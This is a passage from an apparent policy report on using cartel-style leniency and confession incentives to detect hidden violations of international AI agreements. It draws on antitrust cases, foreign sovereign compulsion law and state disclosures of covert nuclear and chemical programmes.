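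Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc set up the cartels in vitamins A and E at a two-day meeting in Zurich in September 1989. They froze each producer's market share at its 1988 level. Each year they converted the shares into tonnages for every region and country in what they called "the budget", and they exchanged sales figures every month. A firm that was substantially over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others to compensate. Between 1990 and 1998, the average European price of vitamin E rose from ECU 18.60 (the ECU was the euro's forerunner) to ECU 31.10 per kilogram.

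American investigators had been looking into the vitamin industry for more than two years before anyone confessed, according to Hammond, and had already found conspiracies in smaller markets such as niacin and choline chloride. Those cases produced leads into vitamins A, C and E, and Hammond says these leads prompted Rhône-Poulenc to seek leniency. Rhône-Poulenc had also agreed in December 1998 to combine its main businesses with those of the German company Hoechst, and its managers may have wanted to deal with the cartel before the merger, though Hammond doesn't mention this.

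Rhône-Poulenc went to the American authorities before it approached the European Commission on 12 May 1999. Roche and BASF had written to the Commission about a week earlier offering to cooperate, but had sent no evidence. Rhône-Poulenc sent a written account of the vitamin A and E cartels on 19 May, which made it the first to provide decisive proof. The next day, the American authorities announced their cases against Roche and BASF. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999), Spratling said that Rhône-Poulenc's information was what the Antitrust Division had needed to crack the largest antitrust conspiracy it had found.

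The table shows the main fines. The EU Court of First Instance reduced the European Commission's fines on BASF and Daiichi (*The CFI reduces the fines imposed on BASF*, 2006). The court thought the Commission had undervalued both firms' cooperation and had failed to show that BASF led or instigated four of the cartels.

| Company | Home country | US fine | EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche | Switzerland | $500 million | €462 million |
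| BASF | Germany | $225 million | €236.8 million |
| Takeda | Japan | Part of a joint total of $137 million | €37.1 million |
| Daiichi | Japan | Part of the same $137 million | €18 million |
| Eisai | Japan | Part of the same $137 million | €13.2 million |
| Rhône-Poulenc | France | None | €5 million |

The Commission gave Rhône-Poulenc full immunity for vitamins A and E, the first time it had granted full immunity to any firm. It fined the company €5 million for vitamin D3, where Roche had provided the decisive evidence. The American authorities also agreed not to prosecute Rhône-Poulenc's staff. Eleven executives from other firms in the vitamins investigation went to prison in the United States.

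Six of the executives who served time were senior Swiss and German managers of Roche and BASF. No American court could have imprisoned them if they had stayed in Europe, but they flew to the United States to plead guilty. Hammond believes they could see other countries becoming less tolerant of cartels and did not want to spend their lives as fugitives. He had a stake in that explanation, and he acknowledges that they probably had personal reasons too, but their decision suggests that an authority can influence people it cannot arrest.

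Leniency did not protect Rhône-Poulenc everywhere. In September 1999 it pleaded guilty in Canada along with Roche, BASF, Daiichi and Eisai, and the five firms' fines came to C$88.4 million, according to Swissinfo. Australia's competition authority, the ACCC, took Rhône-Poulenc's local subsidiary to court even though the subsidiary had fully cooperated (*Court hearing on vitamins price fix case*). American customers could sue as well. The Los Angeles Times (1999) describes a settlement between seven vitamin makers and about 300 food producers and other corporate buyers. A firm that confesses to one foreign authority may therefore have to deal with several others.

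France does not seem to have punished Rhône-Poulenc for cooperating with the Americans. The Commission's account of proceedings elsewhere lists only the American and Canadian cases.

### Air cargo and trucks

In the air cargo cartel, airlines coordinated their fuel and security surcharges from 1999 to 2006. The German airline Lufthansa had already confessed when investigators searched airline offices in Europe and the United States in February 2006. It received immunity from both the European Commission and the American authorities.

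In November 2010 the Commission fined the other participants about €799 million. They were Air Canada, Air France-KLM, British Airways, Cargolux of Luxembourg, Cathay Pacific of Hong Kong, Japan Airlines, LAN of Chile, Martinair of the Netherlands, Qantas of Australia, the Scandinavian airline SAS and Singapore Airlines. An EU court annulled most of these fines in 2015 because the decision was contradictory, but the Commission issued a new decision in 2017 with fines of about €776 million. American fines across the industry exceeded $1.8 billion.

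Air France-KLM's penalties give a rough idea of what Lufthansa avoided. The Commission fined Air France and KLM about €310 million, and they agreed to pay another $350 million in the United States. Lufthansa still paid $85 million to settle claims by American customers. There is no public sign that Germany punished Lufthansa for confessing to the Americans.

The trucks cartel was almost entirely European. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, summarise the case as an example of how leniency works. Truck makers coordinated the prices of medium and heavy trucks and when they would pass on the cost of meeting new emissions rules. MAN, a German company, revealed the cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. In 2016 the Commission fined Daimler of Germany, DAF of the Netherlands, Iveco of Italy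 and the Swedish group Volvo/Renault a total of €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues note that Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco earned reductions that depended on when and how fully they cooperated. Scania, another Swedish company, refused to settle, and the Commission fined it €880 million in 2017.

British investigators were looking into truck makers in 2010, and the Commission carried out its own raids in January 2011, after MAN had confessed. MAN may therefore have feared, as Rhône-Poulenc did, that someone would soon find its cartel anyway.

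The trucks case is weaker evidence about foreign confessions than the Rhône-Poulenc and Lufthansa cases. MAN confessed in Brussels, but Germany belongs to the EU and helped write the rules MAN had broken, so the German government had little reason to object when an EU institution enforced them. Rhône-Poulenc and Lufthansa confessed to American authorities, over which their own governments had no control.

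### Lysine, where nobody had to confess

The lysine cartel came to light because an executive at Archer Daniels Midland, a US member, became an FBI informant and secretly recorded the cartel's meetings. No firm had decided to confess. The other members included Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko in Japan and Sewon in South Korea. The members had invented a trade association as cover, written false documents and arrived at meetings at different times, but on the tapes they laughed at the idea that an antitrust authority might catch them.

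The foreign members faced penalties in several countries here too. *Canadian Competition Law and Policy Developments* (1998) reports that in Canada, a court convicted Ajinomoto and fined it C$3.5 million, and the American arm of Sewon pleaded guilty. But investigators needed months of police work and one person who could get into the cartel's meetings, rather than a firm persuaded that confessing was in its interest. Leniency would have been of little use because the members were so sure that nobody would catch them.

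The tapes also made later confessions more likely. The lysine investigation led to the citric acid case, which led to cases in three other chemicals. Once the public had heard about the recordings, executives in other cartels must have found it harder to dismiss the risk of being caught.

### What the confessing firms had in common

Rhône-Poulenc, Lufthansa and MAN were private companies that made their own decisions. Governments owned shares in some of the other air cargo carriers. Singapore's government owned a majority of Singapore Airlines through an investment company, and the governments of Sweden, Denmark and Norway together owned half of SAS. Neither was the airline that confessed. One case can't show that state ownership prevents confession, but a government shareholder could plausibly make a firm more cautious about giving evidence to foreigners.

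All three firms also depended on the markets where they confessed. An airline can't serve New York or Frankfurt while hiding from the authorities there. Rhône-Poulenc sold vitamins in the United States and could not easily have replaced its customers there. The same incentive led Sappi, a South African paper company, to report a carbonless paper cartel to the European Commission. In 2001 the Commission granted Sappi full immunity and fined ten other companies a total of more than €310 million.

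The attitude of home governments may have mattered even more. By 2002 Canada, Britain, Germany, France, South Korea and several other countries had announced their own leniency programmes. Britain had removed a clause that excluded antitrust from its legal assistance treaty with the United States, and over 100 German police officers had searched companies for the Americans in the wastewater case. These governments had good reason to help. A French firm that exposed a worldwide vitamin cartel, for example, also helped France, because the cartel overcharged French farmers as well as American ones.

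Switzerland had once treated an informant from the vitamin industry differently. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a Roche manager in Basel, gave the European Commission documents about discounts the company offered loyal customers. The Commission fined Roche in 1976, but Swiss police had already arrested Adams, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses because it had failed to protect him properly. Adams was an individual, not a firm seeking leniency, but his case shows that a home government can punish a confession abroad as a betrayal.

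An AI agreement could easily produce more cases like his. A hidden training run might harm the rest of the world while giving the developer's country a military or economic advantage. That country's government would then have a motive to punish whoever confessed, which France did not have in the vitamins case. The known cartel cases also leave out firms that kept quiet because they feared their governments, so these cases probably make confession abroad look safer than it is.

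### Asian firms stop applying in Brussels, then return

Asian companies were cooperating with the European Commission as early as the vitamins case. Daiichi, Eisai and Takeda contacted it in June 1999, within about two months of Rhône-Poulenc, and eventually received fine reductions of 30% to 50%. Before they did so, however, Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc had already approached the Commission, and the American authorities had announced their cases against Roche and BASF.

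More recently, applications from Asian companies stopped for several years and then resumed, according to Jaspers's speech on damages. Mondaq's account of the speech, published by early 2026, doesn't include the number of applicants or their home countries. A return by Japanese car-parts makers would be weak evidence of whether a Chinese data-centre company would confess to a foreign authority.

It is also unclear why the applications stopped. The pandemic and the growth of damages claims might explain part of the gap, since both discouraged firms elsewhere from applying. Firms may also have complied better with the law. But Asian companies kept selling heavily in Europe during those years, so depending on a foreign market is evidently not enough to make firms confess there. They must also believe that the authority may catch them and that confessing will leave them better off.

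### Which firms an enforcing state could reach in the chip-diversion case

In the chip-diversion case, an enforcing state such as the United States would have most leverage over the supplier and the assembler. Nvidia and Super Micro are American companies, and the Taiwanese firms that make chips and build servers depend on American customers and on American and Dutch equipment, so losing access could cost them far more than a fine. A broker with a shell company has few assets to seize and can set up another company, though he may need American banks or want to travel. A data-centre operator with only domestic customers may need nothing from the enforcing state except more chips, and would need those less as its own country's chip makers improved. But the broker and the operator are the most likely to know where the chips are. The operator would be easier to pressure if its own government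 enforced the agreement too. A Chinese operator with no American business still depends on permits, electricity and customers in China, so Beijing could give it a strong reason to confess.

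## Collusion ordered or protected by a government

A Chinese data-centre operator might confess to hiding chips if its government wanted it to, but the government might also have ordered it to hide them. Immunity from a foreign authority would then be less attractive, because that authority's courts might dismiss the case on the grounds that the operator had obeyed its own government, leaving little punishment to waive. The operator's managers might also go to prison at home for handing over the evidence. In the reporting game, government backing therefore lowers the removable sanction, F, and raises retaliation, R.

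### From ignorance to direct participation

Governments can be involved in collusion to very different degrees. *The Role of Foreign Governments*, a chapter of an antitrust casebook, lists state ownership, laws that play some part in the collusion, endorsement, encouragement and compulsion. The table puts the main possibilities in order.

| The government's role | Example | Protection in an American court |
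|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | France and the 1990s vitamins cartel, as far as anyone has shown | None |
| Tolerance | A Swiss watchmakers' agreement that Swiss law permitted | None |
| Encouragement | London reinsurers whose conduct suited British policy | None |
| Compulsion | Venezuela's order to oil companies in 1960 to stop supplying a refinery | A complete defence, if the order was genuine and covered the conduct |
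| Direct participation | Oil production limits set by OPEC's member governments | Often enough to end the case |

In the reinsurance case, *Hartford Fire* (1993), the British government told the US Supreme Court that the reinsurers had acted in line with British law and policy. This did not help them because, as the Second Circuit's *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021) explains, a firm that can obey both countries' laws has to obey both. A law also does not protect firms that procured it. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled against American banks that had induced Mexican officials to give them a monopoly over sisal, a plant fibre. A developer that had lobbied its defence ministry to start a secret AI programme might have the same problem.

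Government encouragement can be hard to distinguish from compulsion. For example, an official might phone a developer's chief executive and say that the country would benefit from a larger model than the agreement allows. This is not an order, but the executive may know that the official decides whether to renew the company's licence.

### Four ways to defeat a case

American law has four doctrines that can stop a case because of a foreign government's role. One of them, foreign sovereign compulsion, is a defence for a firm that a foreign government forced to break American antitrust law. The leading example is *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc* (Wright, 1970). Interamerican planned to refine cheap Venezuelan oil in New Jersey, mainly for export. One of its main shareholders, Miguel Moreno, had served the junta that took power in Venezuela's 1948 coup, and a later government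 disliked him. In March 1960 a Venezuelan commission told two oil producers that no more of their oil was to reach Interamerican. The producers complied, and Interamerican sued them for boycotting it.

Wright dismissed the suit. He reasoned that a firm in Venezuela had no choice but to obey, and that without this defence American companies would have to choose which of the two countries to do business in. The order was only oral, and a Venezuelan lawyer swore that the officials had no power to give it. Wright refused to consider whether the order was valid under Venezuelan law. He found it enough that officials had given it and that the companies had not sought it.

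According to the Second Circuit, courts have generally required both a government order and a significant risk of substantial penalties for disobeying it, and some have also required the firm to make every effort to comply with American law, for instance by asking its own government to relax the rule. The defence covers only conduct the government actually compelled.

The act of state doctrine stops American courts from judging the validity of a foreign government's official acts in its own territory. A private company can rely on it even if no government is a party to the case. But it applies only if the court would have to rule on whether the act was valid, so a judge can still find that a ministry ordered a training run if the case doesn't require deciding whether the order was valid.

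Sovereign immunity protects the foreign government itself from being sued. Under a 1976 American statute, it doesn't cover commercial activity, and judges must decide whether an act is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. A government that buys furniture for its embassy is therefore acting commercially. Similarly, a security ministry that bought chips through a broker might have no immunity for the purchase, even if the chips were for a weapons programme.

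Courts applied both doctrines after a trade union, the International Association of Machinists, sued OPEC and its 13 member states in 1978 for fixing the price of oil. The trial judge dropped OPEC from the case because nobody had properly served it with the complaint. He held that the member states were immune because setting the terms of oil exports is a task of government. In 1981 an appeals court upheld the result under the act of state doctrine instead, because a ruling on oil prices could have disrupted American diplomacy. Rueda (2001) lists several other oil cases that American courts turned away.

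The fourth doctrine, comity, is a court's restraint out of respect for another state's law. It is the least predictable of the four because judges weigh up to ten factors, including how badly the two countries' laws conflict, where the firms come from, how a ruling would affect foreign relations, whether the court could enforce it, and whether a treaty covers the matter.

### The Chinese vitamin C case

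By 2001 Chinese producers had about 60% of the world market for vitamin C. A price war had begun in 1996, and in 1997 the Chinese government required exporters to join a committee that coordinated their prices. An exporter that undercut those prices could lose part of its quota or its right to export.

China replaced this system in 2002, just after it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). An official industry chamber now checked each export contract and stamped it with a seal, known as a chop, if it met the agreed minimum price. The minimum was $3.35 per kilogram for much of the period. Companies could resign from the committee, and China told the WTO that it had given up "export administration" of vitamin C. But manufacturers kept meeting and often tried to agree on prices far above the minimum. In June 2003 six of them agreed on $9.20, but within weeks all six were quoting lower prices.

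American buyers sued four manufacturers in 2005. The manufacturers largely accepted that they had coordinated prices but argued that Chinese law required it. In 2006 China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief supporting them, the first time the Chinese government had officially appeared in an American court. The ministry described the alleged cartel as a pricing system that the government had mandated. The buyers replied that the ministry had not identified any written law ordering the price agreement. They also produced an announcement in which the chamber said the manufacturers had agreed to control exports "without any government intervention".

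The trial court refused to dismiss the case. One manufacturer settled for $10.5 million, and two more settled for $22.5 million and $500,000 just before the jury began deliberating. In March 2013 the jury found the fourth manufacturer, Hebei Welcome, liable along with its parent company, and found that China had not "actually compelled" the agreements. The court trebled the damages and, after adjusting for the settlements and legal fees, ordered the two companies to pay about $147.8 million.

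In 2016 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict. It held that American judges had to accept a foreign government's official account of its own law if the account was reasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule in June 2018. According to the text of its opinion on FindLaw, judges owe such an account "respectful consideration" but can look at other evidence. They should ask:

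- how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is;
- in what context and for what purpose the government made it;
- how transparent the country's legal system is;
- what authority the official or ministry has;
- whether the statement matches what the government has said before.

The Second Circuit applied this test in 2021 and dismissed the case again, by two votes to one. The majority took the ministry's claims of compulsion with "more than a grain of salt", partly because the ministry wanted to spare Chinese companies a large payment. But they held that comity depends on what Chinese law required on its face, even if officials seldom enforced it, and not on how much pressure the companies were under. On their reading, the law required manufacturers to coordinate market prices as well as the minimum, so nobody could obey both countries' laws. They also considered that the companies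 were Chinese and had acted in China, and that a large judgment would have annoyed China. The majority did not decide whether the compulsion defence applied.

Judge Wesley, who dissented, thought the companies could have obeyed both laws by resigning from the committee or by not colluding on prices above the $3.35 minimum. An executive at one company had testified that the chamber didn't care what they charged above that minimum. Wesley's view fits the evidence better. The $9.20 target was nearly three times the minimum, and the majority opinion describes no penalty when every manufacturer abandoned the target. But in October 2022 the Supreme Court declined to review the dismissal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2022).

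The three manufacturers that settled paid a total of $33.5 million. Hebei did not settle and ended up owing nothing. A firm that expects its government to intervene may therefore do best by waiting, but leniency works only if waiting is risky.

The result might have been different in a government prosecution. The Second Circuit found the American interest in a private damages claim weaker because the Justice Department had never prosecuted these companies and the State Department had taken no position. If the US government itself prosecuted a violation of an AI agreement, judges would have less reason to worry about disrupting its diplomacy. The agreement itself would also matter, because courts consider relevant treaties when they weigh comity. A government that joined an AI agreement and then ordered a violation would be breaking its own commitment, whereas no such treaty covered vitamin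 C prices.

### When giving evidence abroad is a crime

A leniency applicant has to hand over documents and produce witnesses, and some countries forbid this. Article 4 of China's International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, in force since October 2018, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving foreign countries evidence or assistance for criminal cases without the Chinese authorities' consent. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, also bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. If a breach has serious consequences, the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), revoke its business licence and fine the managers responsible.

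These two laws cover most of what the US Antitrust Division would want from an applicant in China. The firm could ask officials for permission, but if they had ordered the violation, the request would warn them that the firm was about to confess. If they had no part in it, they might well agree, though perhaps not before the firm's marker expired.

A firm could try keeping copies of its records abroad in advance. Article 36 applies to data stored in China, so it may not cover records on a subsidiary's server in Singapore. State-secrets laws are harder to avoid because they apply to the information wherever it is stored. Under China's Criminal Law, someone who illegally gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, or up to life in especially serious cases. A secret government order to train a prohibited model would very probably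 count as a state secret.

Democracies have similar laws. American espionage law allows a life sentence for giving a foreign government national defence information with reason to believe that it will benefit that government. Since 1968 a French "blocking statute" has restricted what the country's companies can tell foreign authorities, and since 1980 it has specifically covered evidence for foreign proceedings. The statute did not stop Rhône-Poulenc from confessing to the American authorities, but a blocking law probably matters much less when the government has no interest in protecting the secret.

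American judges consider how real the danger of punishment under foreign law is. The Second Circuit's opinion cites a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court excused a Swiss company from fully obeying an order to produce documents, because doing so might have been a crime in Switzerland. In 2001 a court rejected a compulsion defence based on British and Canadian blocking statutes aimed at the American embargo on Cuba, because there was no evidence that anybody had enforced the statutes. In 2019 an appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against Chinese banks that had withheld records, although Chinese law forbade disclosing them. The investigation concerned national security, and the court thought the banks had not shown good faith.

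The contempt ruling shows that a foreign court can punish a firm for staying silent, but the court can't protect the firm from retaliation at home for reporting. With F = 100, L = 30 and no retaliation, the firm reports if the chance of detection is above 23%. If it thinks there is an even chance that the foreign court will dismiss the case because of its government's role, the expected value of F falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 38%. Retaliation of 40 then raises the threshold to 88%. If retaliation reaches 50, the firm stays silent however likely detection is.

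### Incomplete orders and disloyal firms

Firms can resent government orders or exploit them. The vitamin C manufacturers repeatedly sold below the prices they had agreed on under official supervision. In 2003 the official who ran their committee complained to the ministry that, without stronger legal backing, only "honest fellows" would follow the rules. In Venezuela, the oil companies were eager to sell to Interamerican and urged it to send someone who knew Venezuelan politics to get the ban lifted.

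This is limited evidence that firms would confess abroad. A manufacturer that broke a price agreement gained sales and risked at most its export rights, whereas a developer that exposed a secret military programme would lose its main customer, and its executives could be imprisoned. The Venezuelan suppliers were unhappy with the ban but still obeyed it.

Governments also rarely order everything a firm does. Judge Wesley would at least have let the buyers claim damages for prices above $3.35, the part of the scheme he thought the manufacturers had chosen. Suppose a ministry orders a developer to carry out one prohibited training run, and the developer then uses the hidden chips to train a commercial model for itself. The developer could claim compulsion for the first run but not for the second, so it could benefit from immunity. But it could hardly confess to the second run without revealing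 the chips and therefore the first run, so it would still face retaliation for exposing the state's secret.

A better reason to expect confessions is that the government may disown the scheme. In a letter, the Venezuelan minister in the Interamerican case later denied knowing that any official representative of the company had discussed its oil purchases in Venezuela, although Interamerican's intermediary had described meeting him to discuss them. Wright found the letter evasive. The oil companies kept their defence because two executives testified about the order and the ministry's weekly newsletter had reported the outcome. A developer in a secret programme would have no such published record to rely on.

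Governments also change their official accounts of their own laws. The Supreme Court's opinion mentions *United States v. McNab* (2003), in which Honduras changed its position and an appeals court held that the country's original account was correct. A developer might find it harder to hold its government to an order that was never published.

A government would have more reason to disown an AI violation than China had to disown its vitamin C policy. The Chinese ministry could say openly that it had required manufacturers to coordinate prices, even if this seemed inconsistent with what China had told the WTO. A government that admitted to ordering a prohibited training run would be confessing to a breach of the agreement. It might prefer to claim that the developer had acted alone and prosecute its executives. The developer would then be punished at home and could lose its compulsion defence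 abroad, because the only witnesses to the order would be officials who denied giving it.

An executive who foresees this may want to leave before the programme is exposed. Suppose he faces a foreign sanction (F) of 60 that immunity would remove, and L is 30. His losses from informing (R) would be 80, even with asylum, because he would lose his home and property. Since R is greater than F, he stays silent whatever the risk of detection. Now suppose he also expects a 50% chance that his government will blame him if the programme is exposed, and that the punishment would be a loss of 100. Asylum would protect him from that punishment, so leaving now avoids an expected loss of 110 on exposure instead of 60. He will confess if the risk of detection is above about 79%.

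The developer could protect itself by insisting on a written order and hiding a copy abroad. It would then have proof against the ministry, much as cartel members have proof against each other. But the ministry might refuse, or might treat the request as disloyal.

### The state-programme case under different governments

In the state-programme case, an authoritarian government's security ministry could probably arrest the developer's executives, stop their families from leaving the country and revoke the company's licences with little interference from the courts. If the developer had no foreign assets and bought its chips at home, a foreign authority would have little to threaten it with. An offer of immunity might interest an engineer who had already moved abroad, or a foreign broker who had supplied the chips, but it would rarely interest the developer.

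A democratic government would have fewer ways to punish the developer informally, but the programme might be just as well hidden. The developer's staff would probably have security clearances and could go to prison for telling foreign inspectors about the training run. Many might also support the project. An engineer who believes her country needs the model to defend itself would lose something if the project ended, and immunity wouldn't compensate her for that.

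Democracies do offer safer ways to object at home. The developer could challenge the order in court. In the United States, intelligence staff and contractors can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to committees of Congress. R is therefore lower for someone who reports the programme inside the country. But the other parties to the agreement would learn of the violation only if the legislators or a later government revealed it. An independent press makes a leak more likely, which raises the detection risk for everyone in the programme. Opposition politicians may also want to expose a programme that their rivals started, unless the opposition also approved it.

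The same legal problem would arise under either kind of government. If an AI agreement accepted compulsion as a complete defence, a developer acting under orders would face no foreign punishment and so would gain nothing from immunity. If the agreement rejected the defence, foreign courts would punish developers for following orders they could not safely refuse. Negotiators could instead allow the defence only to a firm that reported the order as soon as it could without serious danger. With F = 100, L = 30 and R = 40, such a firm would report if the risk of detection were above 54%, whereas with an unconditional defence it would never report. The condition would have little effect on a developer whose staff and property were all within the ministry's reach, because it could rarely report without serious danger. It would have more effect on a developer with offices abroad, which could move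 the key witnesses and records out of the country before telling anyone.

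## States that disclosed covert weapons programmes

A developer that trains a forbidden model on its government's secret orders can seldom confess safely, but the government could confess for both of them. Governments have disclosed secret nuclear and chemical work before. South Africa in 1993, Libya in 2003 and South Korea in 2004 reported nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Syria reported chemical work in 2013 to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither body had a leniency programme, so these governments had other reasons to disclose.

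### South Africa's dismantled bombs

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. *South Africa reveals it had six nuclear weapons until 1990* reports that the country assembled six before ending the programme in 1990, and that it joined the NPT in July 1991. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) describes this as the first time any state had voluntarily given up nuclear weapons.

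De Klerk had little to lose by disclosing the programme. The weapons no longer existed, and the NPT did not oblige a new member to reveal past weapons work, so he was not admitting a breach of the treaty. South Africa had to account for its nuclear material, though, and the inspectors who arrived in 1991 soon suspected a weapons programme because they found a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later said that the government had kept quiet at first because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Nobody offered South Africa a reward for disclosing. The United States had lifted most of its economic sanctions on the day South Africa joined the NPT, but American law had tied those sanctions to apartheid rather than to nuclear weapons.

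IAEA inspectors estimated how much highly enriched uranium South Africa's pilot plant could have produced and compared this with the amount the government had declared. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the two were consistent. Nonpro Archive's *South Africa* (2023) records that the government also said it had destroyed the weapon components, drawings and computer software. This was harder to verify, because a calculation could not rule out that someone had kept copies of the drawings.

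South Africa suffered no penalty, and the IAEA's General Conference asked it only to continue its policy of full transparency. Less than two weeks before de Klerk's speech, North Korea had announced that it would leave the NPT. It accused the United States and the IAEA of double standards, according to India Environment Portal's *US, IAEA flayed for double standards*.

### Libya and the Khan network

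Libya's confession comes closest to a leniency application, because Libya had partners to expose. Its main supplier was a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had directed Pakistan's uranium enrichment. A uranium bomb needs a much higher concentration of one isotope than natural uranium has, and thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges can produce it. Khan sold designs and parts for these centrifuges.

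The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces Libya's dealings with Khan back to January 1984, when he offered centrifuge technology and a Libyan official turned it down as too demanding. Libya bought some drawings and components in 1991, returned in 1995 and eventually ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. It also received documents on how to make a nuclear weapon. Khan's network bought and shipped the equipment through businesses in 13 countries, including Malaysia, Turkey, Switzerland, South Africa and Japan.

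British and American intelligence agencies knew much of this before Libya admitted anything. By April 2000 the British suspected that Khan was supplying Libya, and by July 2002 they had concluded that his network was central to Libya's nuclear weapons programme. They had identified members of the network, banks and shipping companies, and had put off acting to learn more. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission, adds that the Americans had learned that the network supplied Libya's weapon design.

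The agencies then intercepted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, on its way to Libya. On 4 October 2003 officials in the Italian port of Taranto removed five containers holding about 25,000 centrifuge parts. On 10 November American and British officers gave the Malaysian police the names of Khan's chief middleman, Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, and the factory that had made the parts. By the time Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its weapons programmes, investigators were already working on the supply chain without its help.

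### Why Libya confessed, and what it added

American officials credited pressure for Libya's disclosure. The Washington Times (2004) quotes Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, who thought Muammar Gaddafi had decided to "come clean" once President Bush made Gaddafi's position dangerous. But the same article describes months of secret talks before the seizure. Gaddafi had been seeking better relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely to attract investment, and he may have hoped for a while to get it without giving up the weapons.

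The seizure came while Libya was still deciding how much to admit, and the commission considered it a critical factor in Gaddafi's decision. The commission also suggested that slow progress on the bomb may have made the programme easier to abandon. In terms of the reporting game, the seizure raised the detection risk, q, close to certainty, and the slow progress made the remaining loss, L, small. With F = 100, L = 10 and no retaliation, a party confesses once q passes 9%, so Gaddafi may have had enough reason to confess before the ship reached Taranto.

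Libya's confession gave inspectors evidence that espionage had not. In January 2004 the centrifuges and related equipment went to the United States, and the IAEA put the weapon documents under seal. Libya also supplied details of what it had paid the network. Its disclosures corrected some American estimates. Analysts had thought Libya might have a warhead by 2007, which turned out to be unrealistic. They had estimated that it held up to 100 tonnes of mustard agent and about 1,000 chemical bombs, but Libya declared about 24 tonnes and more than 3,500 empty munitions.

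Libya's confession also helped to expose another customer, Iran. Inspectors found that Libya's centrifuge drawings had features in common with Iran's machines, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). Iran had given the IAEA what it called a full account of its nuclear work in October 2003, but had left out drawings of a more advanced centrifuge. It admitted having them in January 2004, after Libya had opened its programme to inspectors.

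The IAEA took almost five years to check what Libya disclosed. The 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate were the easiest to verify. Inspectors compared the total with the producers' documents, counted all 6,367 drums, measured 160 chosen at random and sent samples from 23 others to a laboratory. Libya's purchases were harder to verify because many of its records were missing, so the IAEA also questioned other governments and members of Khan's network. Early in 2007 some of those members revealed that Libya had been dealing with Khan long before 1995. Libya had omitted this from its original account, but then supplied the details.

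The IAEA called some of Libya's statements "consistent" with its findings, meaning that other evidence supported them. It called others, including Libya's account of the whole programme, only "not inconsistent", meaning that it had no evidence against them but too little to confirm them. It still had not established where Libya's uranium gas came from. Libya's chemical declaration was also incomplete. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had withheld. A state that confesses and cooperates may still leave things out, and in the nuclear case other participants had to reveal the gap.

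The IAEA rewarded Libya with a mild response. In March 2004 its Board found that Libya had broken its obligations, but it referred the matter to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised Libya for putting things right, according to a letter from ElBaradei (2004), the IAEA's director general.

### What happened to the suppliers

Khan's suppliers included both conspirators and dupes, much as in the chip-smuggling cases. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) reports that Tahir offered SCOPE, a Malaysian factory, what looked like an order for oil and gas parts. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant whom Tahir had placed there, collected the drawings once each part was finished and deleted the computer copies, telling staff he was protecting trade secrets. Even Malaysia's nuclear experts could not tell for certain from photographs that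 the parts were for a centrifuge.

The police cleared SCOPE's managers, but the investigation was awkward because the prime minister's son owned a stake in SCOPE's parent group (Taipei Times, 2008). The police's conclusion is still plausible, because the IAEA found from interviews that engineers who designed nuclear facilities for Libya in 1986 had known only that the work was secret and that the plants had to suit a hot, dry climate.

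Punishments varied with the country:

- **Malaysia** detained Tahir without trial in 2004 and released him in 2008. The United States imposed sanctions on him, Khan, 11 other people and three companies in January 2009, according to the US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009). It lifted the measures against Tahir in December 2019, Visual Compliance (2019) records.
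- **Switzerland** convicted Tinner, his father and his brother in 2012 under a plea deal that sent none of them back to prison. Tinner had told Swiss television in 2009 that he was the one who tipped off the Americans about the shipment to Libya.
- **South Africa** dropped its charges against Johan Meyer, whose factory had built piping for Libya's enrichment plant, after he agreed to testify. Two of his associates later pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences.

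Meyer's deal most closely resembles leniency. If Tinner's account is true, he too was a participant who betrayed the scheme while it was running, though secretly and through an intelligence service. Neither man could have looked up in advance what he would get for confessing.

Pakistan treated Khan in almost the opposite way to a leniency programme. On 4 February 2004 he apologised on Pakistani television and accepted responsibility. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him confined to his home, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him directly, although he was its most valuable witness. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reports that Khan later withdrew his confession, saying he had not made it freely. Pakistan lifted the restrictions on him in 2009. A leniency authority, if it had accepted the organiser at all, would have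 required him to testify against everyone else. Khan received his pardon after others had exposed him, and it came from a government that his confession had cleared of involvement.

### South Korea's experiments

South Korea disclosed much smaller violations because a new agreement required it to report more of its nuclear research. The agreement, an Additional Protocol that also gives the IAEA wider access, came into force in February 2004. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that South Korea told inspectors about secret laboratory experiments in enriching uranium when it submitted its first declaration under the protocol on 23 August.

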